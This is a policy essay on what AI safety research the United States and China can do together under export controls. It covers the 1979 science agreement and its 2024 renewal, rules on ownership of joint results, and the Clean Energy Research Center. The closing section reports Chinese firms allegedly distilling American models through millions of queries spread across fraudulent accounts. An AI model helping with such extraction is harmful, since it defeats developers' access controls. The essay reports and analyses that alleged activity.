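# What AI safety research the United States and China can still do together under export controls

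## The question and how to test an answer

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat it as a matter of national security. Both also say they want to reduce its risks. In technical AI safety research, scientists study how AI systems fail, what harm people could do with them, and how to keep them reliable and under control. American and Chinese scientists already do some of this work together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers from these two countries collaborate more than those of any other pair, both on AI safety and on other subjects. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' largest foreign partner, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

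Washington and Beijing amended and extended their 1979 science agreement in 2024, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). But US-led restrictions keep the most advanced AI chips out of China, and Washington accuses China of extracting capabilities from American models. The question is which safety research the two countries can still do together under these conditions.

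### Why rivals might cooperate, and what they fear

Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write that AI misuse and malfunctions in one place can cause harm anywhere. Their paper, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, is a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They also give a commercial reason to cooperate, which is that a few notorious incidents could turn the public against the technology everywhere. They draw a comparison with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but still share information on aviation safety.

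Criminals are also a problem for both countries. Bucknall and colleagues point to agreements between the two governments to fight money laundering through cryptocurrency, which neither could stop alone. Each side may also misread the other, for instance by mistaking a runaway program for a deliberate attack. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue for regular talks before that happens. Experts cited by Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* also see room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management, despite the accusations of theft.

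The fears are just as concrete. Bucknall and colleagues sort them into four:

- Joint work might push the whole field towards more dangerous systems.
- It might help the rival more than oneself.
- It might expose secrets from outside AI, as when a team has to describe its country's digital infrastructure in order to study AI-aided attacks on it.
- A partner in bad faith might plant a back door in shared software.

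Safety and capability are hard to separate in practice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to steer a model's behaviour, is a safety technique that also makes models perform better.

Talks carry some of the same risk. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former officials recommend safety talks because they would show Washington something of Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a reasonable argument for an American audience, but a Chinese official would worry about revealing those same things.

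In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du describe the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. A laboratory that slows down alone may lose its edge, and one that reports a failure makes others safer but bears the burden itself and may reveal weaknesses to attackers. They conclude that cooperation should be narrow. In their view, the United States can gain from it without trusting China, sharing frontier models or slowing its own development.

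Such narrow cooperation has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible because both countries stood to gain from fewer accidental escalations, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Both countries also stand to gain from much AI safety research, but whether they can share it without revealing anything sensitive depends on the details of each project.

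### Models, weights and tests

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report with co-leads in Beijing and Cambridge, defines the frontier by capability. It sets no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing used to build it, so the models that qualify change as the technology advances.

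A model's weights are the numbers that training repeatedly adjusts until the model performs well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections between nodes in a neural network. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, retrain it and try to remove its safeguards, so for most purposes the weights are the model. Developers of open-weight models post the weights for anyone to download, while developers of closed models keep them and typically let customers send requests over the internet. Casper and colleagues put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability, and note that nobody can reverse a release.

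This difference matters a good deal here because most American frontier models are closed, while Chinese companies seek wide adoption of open ones, according to *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, also restrict access to their models in China. An American scientist can therefore download a leading Chinese model and study its internal workings without asking its maker for special access, but a Chinese scientist usually can't do the same with a leading American model.

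An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score. In red-teaming, people search for inputs that make the model misbehave. An uplift study measures how much a model helps people with a task by comparing those who use it with those who have only, for example, an internet connection. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining the computations that produce it. An outsider can run many evaluations by sending a model questions, but most interpretability research needs the model's weights or equivalent access to its internals.

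An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge may reach certain countries, people or uses. A conversation can count as an export if it releases controlled technology to a foreign national, even inside an American laboratory.

### Why chips matter for research

Developers train and run large models on specialised chips, and the computing power these chips provide is usually called compute. Some safety research needs only a laptop, but Bucknall and colleagues note that parts of the most advanced safety research demand a great deal of compute because the models under study are so large.

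Testing also needs compute. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can often get further when they use more compute, but most evaluations cap how much they can use. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, shows that raising the cap changes the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve, and even the apparent speed of progress. A laboratory short of chips may therefore rate a model as less dangerous than it is. Two laboratories with different caps may also disagree about the same model, and if one is in Beijing and the other in California, each has a reason to suspect the other's motives before it checks whether their caps differed.

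The gap in computing between the biggest American and Chinese sites is large. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This figure compares two sites, not the countries' total capacity. Lending Chinese safety researchers some American computing could help, but the chips that run safety experiments can also train a weapon-design model, and promises about their use are hard to check from outside.

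### Four degrees of working together

"Cooperation" covers arrangements that have little in common legally or politically, so it helps to separate four degrees of it by what one side gives the other.

In **parallel work**, each side publishes its own research and reads what the other publishes. Two American competitors did this in late 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the record of the company's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Anthropic's chief science officer responded by publishing his company's curve in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Neither company had to show the other anything it was unwilling to publish.

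In an **exchange of methods or results**, one side sends something directly to the other, such as test questions, a way of scoring answers, an unpublished finding, or a warning about an incident. The permissive action links case was a one-way exchange of this kind.

In a **joint project**, people from both sides plan and carry out a single piece of work. For example, the American and British AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together in 2024. Rivals have also run joint projects. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods for verifying nuclear agreements in the Joint Verification Experiment.

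**Shared access to models or computing** means that one side lets the other use an unreleased model, its weights or a computing cluster. Bucknall and colleagues discuss an international cluster for safety research, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN, and note that it would be open to misuse and tampering.

A joint project can become shared access without anyone deciding that it should, because a joint test may require privileged access to the model. The label on a proposal is therefore a poor guide to its risk.

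### The test

Four questions, asked of each form of cooperation, show whether it is possible and whether it is likely to last.

1. Does a controlled item or controlled knowledge cross the border?
2. Who receives it?
3. Does it raise the rival's capability or expose one's own weaknesses?
4. Will both governments permit it, and keep permitting it when relations worsen?

The questions about items and recipients are mainly legal, and a lawyer can usually answer them. Universities and companies already ask them. National guidance, for example, tells academics to check a partner's name against sanctions lists, look for military links and consult the US list of controlled goods and technologies.

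Capability and exposure are matters of judgement, and that judgement can be strict even between friendly organisations. In October 2026 the American non-profit METR assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A company that withholds this much from a public report by an assessor it invited is very unlikely to send the same material to a Chinese laboratory.

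Answering the question about governments requires a forecast. Bucknall and colleagues observe that precautions that are adequate while a technology seems harmless may become inadequate once its military importance is clear, as happened with nuclear research. The forecast also depends on a project's length, because officials have five chances to end a five-year project that needs a new licence every year, whereas a single exchange of documents is over before the next crisis.

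### An easy case: a published paper on testing methods

Suppose a team at an American university finds a way to detect whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training, which would inflate its score. The team posts a paper on the method online, and colleagues in Shanghai read it.

*Does anything controlled cross the border?* No, because the Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on exports of civilian and dual-use technology, don't apply to published material. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software counts as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on its further spread, for example in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. Before publication, the team may also send its manuscript to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers if it intends to make the work public on acceptance. The exemption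 excludes some encryption software and files that let a machine produce firearms, but neither exclusion affects a paper like this one. Unpublished code or private advice to the readers in Shanghai would need a separate answer.

*Who receives it?* Anyone can get it. For most technology, whether an exporter needs a licence can depend on the recipient, but these regulations do not apply to published material, so they do not require the team to screen readers.

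*Does it raise the rival's capability or expose a weakness?* It does very little of either. A better test measures a model without improving it, and a method for catching leaked questions contains nothing about American infrastructure. Other papers on testing would carry more risk. To find the most a model can do, evaluators use techniques that draw out its best performance, and those techniques can also improve the model in ordinary use. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" markedly raised scores on many tasks, and some developers have since built it into their products. A detailed test for a dangerous ability can also help someone who is trying to create that ability measure their progress. The law might treat such a paper exactly like the harmless one, but its authors would still have good reason to withhold parts of it.

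*Will both governments keep permitting it?* The prospects are good on the American side, because the team needs no export licence that could be revoked, and no official can recall a paper that thousands of people have downloaded. Washington could still narrow the exemption for future papers, as it has amended the section three times since adopting it in June 2016. If the colleagues in Shanghai reply with a paper of their own, they must follow Beijing's rules on what may leave China, which the American exemption does not change.

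## How the science agreement works and what the 2024 protocol removed

The American team's paper could reach Shanghai without any agreement between the two governments, but government laboratories have less freedom. When US agencies and Chinese ministries have posted staff in each other's offices or run studies together, they have usually done so under the 1979 science agreement. The two governments renewed it in December 2024, but the renewed version allows little work on AI.

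### An umbrella text and its protocols

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the agreement on 31 January 1979, weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. The original text, available in the USC US-China Institute's *U.S.-China Agreement on Scientific and Technological Exchange* (1979), has eleven articles. It covers agriculture, energy, space, health, the environment, earth sciences and engineering, plus any other field the two sides add. The two countries may exchange scientists and students, share information, do joint research and hold conferences, but the agreement does not oblige either of them to start a project or spend money. Under Article 5, the partners agree on how to cover the costs of each activity, and every activity depends on the availability of funds.

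The projects come from implementing protocols, which are narrower agreements between agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress, estimates that there are about 30 protocols and 40 further sub-agreements. The US departments of agriculture, energy, and health and human services have the most. A protocol can set the subject and procedures, how costs are divided and who owns the results. The agencies provide the money. Starting in 2002, for example, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded China's disease-control agency $14.8 million over five years for research on HIV and AIDS, according to the US State Department's *U.S.-China* (2009).

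Most of the substantive bargaining happens over the sub-agreements. In *From Collaboration to Controversy*, a history of the agreement's origins, DeMarco (2024) traces this to China's wish for an umbrella text that matched the ones it had just signed with France and West Germany. Beijing sent its draft on 1 January 1979. The Americans answered two days later with a version that kept much of the Chinese wording, and the details went into the sub-agreements.

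A joint commission plans and monitors the work, led by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and China's Ministry of Science and Technology. The commission is supposed to meet every year, but the heads of the two bodies have typically met every other year and left the years between to their staff. Administering the agreement costs little. A State Department report on 2014 and 2015, excerpted by beSpacific, put the cost to each of eight federal agencies at an average of 11 percent of 90 employees' salaries.

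A 1991 annex sets out who owns inventions from joint work. The agreement lasts five years at a time, and both governments must consent to each extension. Under Article 11, ending the agreement does not affect the validity or duration of the protocols made under it. But some protocols have the same end date as the agreement, so the 2018 renewal, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Scientific and Technological Cooperation* (2018), had to extend those protocols for five years as well. Anyone planning a long project therefore has to check the end date of the particular protocol.

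### What force it has, and what scientists can do without it

The agreement is not a treaty that needed the Senate's consent, and Article 6 makes all activities under it subject to each country's laws and regulations, so an American agency can't use it to avoid an export licence. DeMarco shows that this was true from the start. Joint work on communications satellites and nuclear energy needed its own export-control review, and Washington loosened its export controls on China in the 1980s without changing the agreement. The agreement also ranks below China's laws and regulations, according to China IPR, a blog on Chinese intellectual property law.

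The agreement gives US agencies standing terms on matters such as ownership, publication and travel. It has also given Chinese institutions political permission. A Chinese university could point to the agreement if someone asked why it was working with Americans. According to *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, the US government took the old agreement to govern only its own work, while the Chinese government saw it as support for scientific cooperation in general, inside and outside government.

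Scientists outside government don't need the agreement to write papers together, meet at conferences or exchange unpublished findings, as long as they respect export rules, visa conditions and their employers' policies. CSIS credits these scientists with most of the research that the two countries do together. It also suggests that universities could publicly endorse the agreement and promise to follow its principles, such as transparency and reciprocity, in their work with China. A university or non-profit group working on AI safety could do this now, although the promise would give it no legal protection.

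### What the partners exchanged: folic acid and influenza

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Beijing Medical University began studying child health together in 1991. Their best-known project concerned neural-tube defects, in which the brain or spine of a fetus does not close properly. Doctors already had evidence that folic acid, a B vitamin, could prevent many of these defects, but they did not know how well a small daily dose of folic acid alone would work across a whole population.

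From 1993 to 1995 a public health campaign in China asked women to take 400 micrograms of folic acid a day, from their premarital medical examination until the end of the third month of pregnancy. *Prevention of Neural-Tube Defects with Folic Acid in China* (Berry, Li, Erickson and colleagues, 1999) compared 130,142 women who took the pills at some point with 117,689 who took none. In a northern region where neural-tube defects were common, the rate was 4.8 per 1,000 pregnancies among women who took no folic acid and 1.0 per 1,000 among those who took it around the time of conception. In a southern region the rates were 1.0 and 0.6. The researchers did not randomly assign women to take the pills, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but it is hard to explain the nearly fivefold difference in the north that way. CSIS says the work has helped prevent millions of birth defects.

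The Chinese side provided access to a very large population and to the health workers who could reach it, and the CDC contributed its experience in epidemiology. Supporters of the agreement still cite access to large groups of research subjects and long-running health studies as one of its main benefits to Americans. Neither side had to hand over a valuable technology, because the vitamin was cheap and familiar, and the results appeared in a medical journal anyone could read.

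On influenza, the partners mostly exchanged people and information. A Chinese disease-control official worked at CDC headquarters in Atlanta, while dozens of CDC staff lived in China. The State Department credits this arrangement with the fast and accurate sharing of information about the 2009 H1N1 outbreak. In 2007 the US Geological Survey fitted waterfowl in China with satellite transmitters to learn how their movements spread bird flu. The department compiled these examples for the agreement's thirtieth anniversary, so they are unlikely to include failures. But CSIS also calls the joint surveillance critical to improving the seasonal flu vaccine.

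The Congressional Research Service cites reports that China withheld influenza strains that the United States needed for its vaccines. Article 7 of the agreement commits each side only to its "best efforts" to provide access to data and materials, so the United States had little to enforce. A similarly worded agreement to exchange AI safety data would have the same weakness, since a partner could share harmless findings and withhold alarming ones.

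### When the agreement lapsed

For decades the renewals were nearly a formality, until talks over the ownership annex dragged on in 2016 and the governments resorted to short extensions. In 2018 they signed two documents. The U.S. Department of State's *Protocol between the United States of America and China extending the Agreement* (2018) was signed on 22 and 27 June. The full renewal, signed on 17 and 22 September, amended the annex and extended the agreement for five years from 27 August 2018, the day after the previous term ended. The Congressional Research Service dates the amended renewal to 27 June 2018 and seems to have treated the two documents as one.

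The next term ended in late August 2023. Reuters reported that the Biden administration wanted six more months while it sought authority to negotiate stronger terms. The two sides signed that extension in Beijing on 31 August, a few days late, according to the library record for *Scientific and technical cooperation* (2023). They agreed on another six months in February 2024. The agreement lapsed on 27 August 2024 without a replacement.

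The United States and China signed the protocol in Beijing on 13 December 2024. It extends the agreement for five years from 27 August 2024, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024) confirms from the Chinese side. The backdating formally closed the gap, as it had in 2018, but for three and a half months agencies could not know whether the agreement would return.

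The agreement was left without an extension in August 2024, but some accounts date the lapse earlier. *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024) puts it in August 2023, and *Decades-Old Research Pact Survives China-U.S. Tensions* (Xu, Zeng and Wang, 2025) counts a delay of nearly 16 months. Both seem to measure from the end of the last full term and ignore the two temporary extensions. *《美中科技合作协定》逾期不续 脱钩又一步？*, a Chinese-language report from the German broadcaster DW, gives 27 February 2024, the day the first extension ran out, because DW had not yet seen a second one.

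### What the 2024 protocol changed

The State Department published the text in April 2025. The largest change is to its scope. Under Article 4 of the 1979 agreement, both governments were to encourage contacts between universities and other organisations as well as between agencies. The new version covers only work between the two governments and, according to CSIS, only in the hard sciences, which leaves out the social sciences and humanities. DeMarco points out that Washington's other science agreements also tend to cover only government exchanges, and that the breadth of the 1979 text probably came from its Chinese model.

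Within government, the protocol covers basic research. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. and China renew science and tech pact* (2024), a State Department official gave earthquake sensor data as an example. This would continue earlier work, since the two countries have shared a network of earthquake sensors in China since the 1980s. *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* (Lan, 2024), in a Chinese state magazine, lists climate, oceanography, geology, and data on influenza and air quality. The State Department also said that the agreement "does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies", the U.S. government's term for technologies it considers especially important to national security.

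New language on the safety of researchers provides that neither government should arbitrarily detain, harass or threaten people over their work under the agreement, or stop them from leaving the country. Washington asked for this out of concern for American scholars doing fieldwork in China. The provision uses "should", which is weaker than the "shall" diplomats use for firm duties. A clause on prompt entry and exit for staff and equipment has been in Article 7 since 1979, although CSIS presents it as part of the same change.

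A new annex on data calls for transparency and reciprocity, and gives agencies a way to exchange government data if they choose to. American scientists had found data from China harder to use since China passed its Data Security Law in 2021. The annex does not suspend that law, so a Chinese agency can still refuse to send a dataset.

The last change requires US federal agencies to clear joint projects in advance with other parts of the US government, according to China IPR's reading of the text. A State Department spokesperson told Han and Razdan, in *Seminal US-China science pact renewed for 5 years*, that this review would cover existing cooperation as well as new proposals. A US official also described an exit clause for non-compliance, according to 24 News HD's *US-China renew stalled scientific cooperation agreement*. An objection from one US department can therefore block a project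 or stop it halfway, even if the project falls within the agreed subjects.

### The argument over renewal

Republican critics objected to both the timing and the substance of the renewal. In a letter the night before the signing, fourteen Republican members of Congress, including John Moolenaar, who chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Secretary of State Antony Blinken to wait. They called renewal "a clear attempt to tie the hands of the incoming administration", which might have wanted to leave the agreement or get a better one. The complaint about timing was the weaker of the two, because the agreement binds no one to any project, and an administration that dislikes it can refuse clearance or not fund the work.

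On substance, the critics argued that China gained far more from the agreement. Representative Andy Barr described the decades of cooperation as potentially "the greatest outpouring of American scientific and technology expertise in history", in ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China*. One critic told VOA (2024), the US government's international broadcaster, that the agreement did not guarantee Americans access to Chinese research or scholars, while China would use it to expand its presence in the United States. Student numbers support the critics' argument. In 2023 about 124,350 Chinese graduate students were studying in the United States, compared with a reported 469 Americans studying in China. The withheld flu strains also support the point about access.

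But the agreement is a poor way to change this. The number of students who come depends on visas and university admissions, and the 2024 protocol no longer covers universities. DeMarco argues more generally that the agreement never caused the problems people blame on it, and that laws and export rules aimed at particular technologies would address them better.

Defenders of the agreement put more weight on what the United States would lose without it. In 1979 a White House official, Benjamin Huberman, expected the country to be the net beneficiary of China's development for 10 to 20 years. By 1987 the Reagan White House reported considerable scientific benefit from the cooperation, and China has since become a scientific peer. CSIS argues that Americans now have more to learn from Chinese laboratories, and that working with them lets Washington see what is going on inside them. Representative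 Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, credited the cooperation with preventing disease and reducing pollution, though he too wanted Congress to oversee the projects. The US-China Business Council welcomed the protections for intellectual property and researchers in *USCBC Applauds the Extension of the Science and Technology Agreement* (2024).

Much of the defence of the agreement in the press came from Deborah Seligsohn, a political scientist at Villanova University who co-wrote the CSIS commentary and spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer and ABC News. She doubted that the next administration would have renewed the agreement, and thought that the Biden team had added safeguards partly to make it acceptable to their successors. On this view, having any agreement at all required a narrow scope. Moolenaar's reaction suggests that the narrow scope won little goodwill, at least at first.

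Congress could still increase its oversight of the agreement. Until 2016 it required regular reports on how the agreement benefited China's economy and military. Bills in the 2023–2024 Congress would have made the State Department give 30 days' notice before entering, renewing or extending such an agreement with China.

### Does the exclusion cover AI safety?

Most published accounts say the agreement excludes AI. ABC News lists AI and quantum computing among the technologies the agreement does not help develop. Lan names AI, semiconductors and quantum computing as exclusions, and McKenzie writes that the agreement explicitly excludes work on developing critical and emerging technologies. If the agreement excludes AI as a subject, it also excludes AI safety research.

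These reports all date from December 2024, about four months before anyone outside the governments could read the text, and they rest largely on official briefings. The White House's list of critical and emerging technologies gives them some support, because the February 2024 version includes techniques for assessing AI and technologies for improving its safety. That version came out ten months before the protocol and does not define the agreement's scope, but an official who wanted to know what Washington meant by "critical and emerging technologies" would probably start there.

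The agreement can also be read as allowing joint research on AI testing. The State Department ruled out help with the *development* of these technologies, and testing a model is different from building it. The department also described the agreement as covering basic research of mutual benefit, and both countries benefit from reliable tests. CSIS's analysis of the published text does not list a ban on AI among the main changes. The existing sub-agreements also include standards and metrology, the science of measurement.

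The US National Institute of Standards and Technology and a Chinese metrology institute might, for example, want to work out how many test questions an evaluation needs before a difference between two scores is meaningful. On the broader reading, this is basic research in an existing field, because the mathematics is the same for AI models as for school examinations. It would be much harder to argue this if the institutes wanted to find the prompts that bring out a model's best performance in chemistry, because they would be looking for abilities as well as measuring them.

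In practice, the American reviewers who clear projects in advance will decide, and they can do so without settling what the words mean. They can reject a proposal because it looks risky or because approving it would be awkward to explain to Congress. It is therefore safer to plan on the restrictive reading. Statistical work with no AI model might be approved, but a project with "AI safety" in its title probably would not be.

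Government testing bodies lose the most from this exclusion. An American institute that wanted to test a model with a Chinese agency, as the Americans and the British did with o1, should not count on the science agreement for support. The exclusion does not affect universities, companies or non-profit groups, because the agreement no longer covers them. It also does not stop the two governments from making separate arrangements on AI, such as the incident channel they agreed in September 2026 to create.

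### The agreement since its renewal

The text attracted little notice when it was published in April 2025. By the end of that month, press reports cited by China IPR suggested that the State Department would close the office that negotiates and oversees science agreements for the whole government. The United States has about 60 such agreements with other countries and international bodies, and more than 2,000 sub-agreements under them. China IPR proposed replacing the office with a joint office of the State Department, the White House science office and the patent office.

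Closing the office would not end the agreement with China, which under its terms runs until late August 2029. The White House science office is still the American executive agent, and the departments can still run their own protocols. But the people who would draft a new protocol, negotiate it and take it through clearance were in the office that was due to close.

Federal research funding also fell steeply, CSIS reported in 2025, and new guidance barred recipients of NIH money from passing any of it to foreign collaborators. The NIH gave the 2002 HIV grant directly to a Chinese agency, but under the new guidance an American university could no longer pay a Chinese partner from its own NIH grant. The State Department was also threatening to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students. CSIS found cooperation between the two governments highly constrained and did not expect that to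 change soon.

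## Who owns joint results: the intellectual property disputes

Once a joint project has passed the American review and secured funding, the partners must still settle who owns what it produces. Intellectual property includes patents on inventions, copyright in writing and software, and trade secrets. The science agreement's annex sets default rules for intellectual property, which the partners can replace with their own. The 2024 renewal builds on the 2018 version of the annex.

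### How the annex divides the rights

The 2018 annex, in the treaty text from the U.S. Department of State, has separate rules for publications. Each government receives a free, irrevocable, worldwide licence to translate, copy and distribute the articles, reports and books that come directly from joint work, so neither can stop the other from circulating a joint paper.

Ownership of inventions, software and other results depends first on who planned the work. Under the annex, a visiting researcher is someone who works at an institution in the other country on a project that the host alone has planned. Unless the host and the researcher's employer agree on ownership before the visit, the host's policies determine the researcher's rights, bonuses and royalties. A Chinese engineer who joins an existing project at an American national laboratory would therefore usually come under the laboratory's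 rules.

In other joint work, the side that employs or sponsors the creators owns the result, and if the creators come from both sides, the two sides own it jointly. Either way, each side may use the result in its own territory and let others use it there. The two sides have to negotiate rights for the rest of the world, taking into account what each contributed.

The side that employs an inventor must promptly tell the other about the invention. The other side may then ask to delay publication to protect its rights, normally for up to six months, which is a long time to hold back an AI safety result. Institutions are supposed to settle disputes between themselves or pass them to their governments. Binding arbitration requires both governments' consent, so a side that expects to lose can refuse it. Rights under the annex survive the end of the agreement, which would have mattered if the 2024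 lapse had become permanent.

### The conflict with China's import regulations

For years the annex was at odds with China's regulations on the import and export of technology. Mark Cohen, who writes China IPR, was among those who warned about the conflict. Suppose an American laboratory licensed a battery design to a Chinese institute for a joint project:

1. The institute's engineers improved the design while the licence was running.
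2. Under the science agreement, the Americans expected an equitable share of the rights to the improvement.
3. Article 27 of the regulations gave the improvement to the party that had made it, in this case the Chinese institute.
4. The regulations prevailed, because they came from the State Council, China's cabinet, which outranks the science ministry that had negotiated the agreement.
5. If the institute's use of the design infringed another company's patent, Article 24 made the American laboratory liable as the supplier.

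Article 27 would also have let an American party keep any improvement it made, so it was less one-sided than Cohen suggests when he quotes it and writes that the regulations gave the Chinese side any technology developed in China. According to the US-China Clean Energy Research Center's *Researchers' Guide to Intellectual Property and Technology Transfer* (2016), a handbook for scientists in a joint programme, both countries had the same default, under which whoever makes an improvement owns it unless the parties agree otherwise. In practice the rule favoured China, because technology under an import contract moves into China and the Chinese recipient usually makes the improvements. Article 24 put the legal risk on the foreign supplier in every case.

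The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the conflict in *U.S.-China Cooperation* (2016), a review of clean-energy cooperation. The review cites patent officials who saw a "potential discrepancy" between Chinese law and the science agreement over improvements to licensed technology. The Department of Energy said it had dealt with differences between the two countries' laws when it drafted the rules for its own joint research centre.

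In March 2018 the United States filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization, arguing that the regulations discriminated against foreigners and so broke the organisation's agreement on intellectual property. China had not yet changed the regulations when the two governments signed the new annex that September. Cohen describes the annex as sidestepping them. It encouraged partners to negotiate ownership in advance, and it tied researchers' rights to their status as visitors or employees. It also included a promise that neither country's rules on inbound technology licences would stop participants from receiving their rights under the annex. This was clearly aimed at provisions like Article 27, but the agreement ranked below the regulations, so an American partner could not be sure that a Chinese court would honour the promise.

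China revised the regulations in March 2019. Cohen credits the trade complaint, though in 2023 he also gave some credit to years of talks with China's science ministry, according to China Daily's *Experts' take on the Sino-US Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2023).

### What Cohen finds wrong with the 2024 text

One of Cohen's objections is to the Chinese translation of "regulations". The English version makes joint work subject to each country's "laws and regulations", but the Chinese version uses 规定, a lower kind of rule that does not bind the courts and that Cohen calls an "enactment". He fears that Chinese officials could use such rules to bring back the old terms on ownership and liability. The risk is probably small for now, because the same sentence requires joint work to be consistent with each country's international obligations, and the United States could complain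 to the World Trade Organization again. Still, a careful check of the translation should have caught the error.

Cohen also criticises the agreement for not requiring the two sides to tell each other which patents have come from joint work. According to the Congressional Research Service, US patent officials in 2017 identified more than 400 Chinese patents that were tied to projects under the agreement and that China had commercialised without any commercial benefit to the United States. Chinese rules from 1986 require scholars abroad to tell their embassy about potential patents in certain circumstances. China's patent office also allows anonymous applications, which Cohen says make it easier to turn someone else's trade secret into a patent. He regrets that the agreement no longer protects private partners, who are often more vulnerable than government agencies. Even so, he prefers this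 text to having no framework.

### The Clean Energy Research Center as a test case

The US-China Clean Energy Research Center, which the two countries' presidents established in 2009, offers the best evidence on whether good ownership rules persuade competitors to share. The Center supported about 1,100 researchers across the two countries, who worked on clean coal, clean vehicles and energy-efficient buildings. Each government funded its own researchers.

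The Center's founders prepared for ownership disputes in more detail than the science agreement did. Every participant had to accept a Technology Management Plan, a contract that American and Chinese lawyers and agencies spent months negotiating, as Lewis (2014) explained in *Hearing on U.S.-China Clean Energy Cooperation*. Participants from both countries would jointly own anything they invented together. If only one side made the invention, it had to negotiate in good faith over a non-exclusive licence for the other. Partners could take disputes they failed to resolve to international arbitration. Participants kept their "background" intellectual property, meaning anything they had created outside the Center, and had no duty to license it.

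GAO reported that the Center had recorded 13 invention disclosures, 26 patent applications and 15 new products by the end of 2015. These totals don't separate joint inventions from those made by one country's researchers alone. But *Managing intellectual property rights in cross-border clean energy collaboration* (Lewis 2014) found that joint work had produced minimal intellectual property. Many participants said the plan eased their concerns, though few had tested it.

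Although the plan could settle who owned a technology, companies mostly kept what they valued to themselves. In the first five years, American participants shared background intellectual property with Chinese organisations in only 3 of more than 80 projects. Several companies saw a risk in sharing with any potential competitor, and three had additional worries about China, such as whether its legal system would protect them. Participants did not generally blame the plan. Nine of the 12 organisations that GAO asked said the Department of Energy could or should do nothing more about the risk, and one American participant used the plan to avoid giving a Chinese company an exclusive licence.

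Some American companies complained that the Center ignored their concerns about sharing basic technology and helped Chinese competitors, particularly in electric vehicles. Few projects shared background property, which suggests that little of this technology was formally transferred, although people can also pass on know-how in conversation.

The partners were more willing to exchange test data. Engineers may have to discharge a battery repeatedly for months or years to learn how it ages, and some of the vehicle teams saved months by sharing their results. In the coal programme, researchers from the two countries produced joint articles, patents, and new or improved research procedures, according to a survey by WRI, an environmental research organisation. AI safety researchers could similarly pool the results of slow or expensive tests.

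### Distillation and the fear of giving query access

The current dispute over distillation concerns property that American companies created on their own, so the annex does not apply to it. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. The technique is legitimate, and developers often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. American companies object when competitors distill their models without permission.

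On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, Federal Bureau of Investigation and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting data from American models on an industrial scale. The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies added that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

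Much of the evidence concerns internet traffic. CyberScoop reports that the agencies describe systems that spread millions of requests across accounts and platforms. According to CyberInsider, the targets were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. American developers had made similar complaints in February. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries.

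24,000 fraudulent accounts are hard to see as ordinary use. The case against the Chinese government is weaker, because knowing about a campaign is different from directing it, and the agencies infer from the scale of the activity that distillation is part of China's industrial policy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures also don't show how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. Lim and Kok report that China called the September accusation "groundless". According to PC Gamer, the Chinese embassy called a similar White House accusation in April "pure slander".

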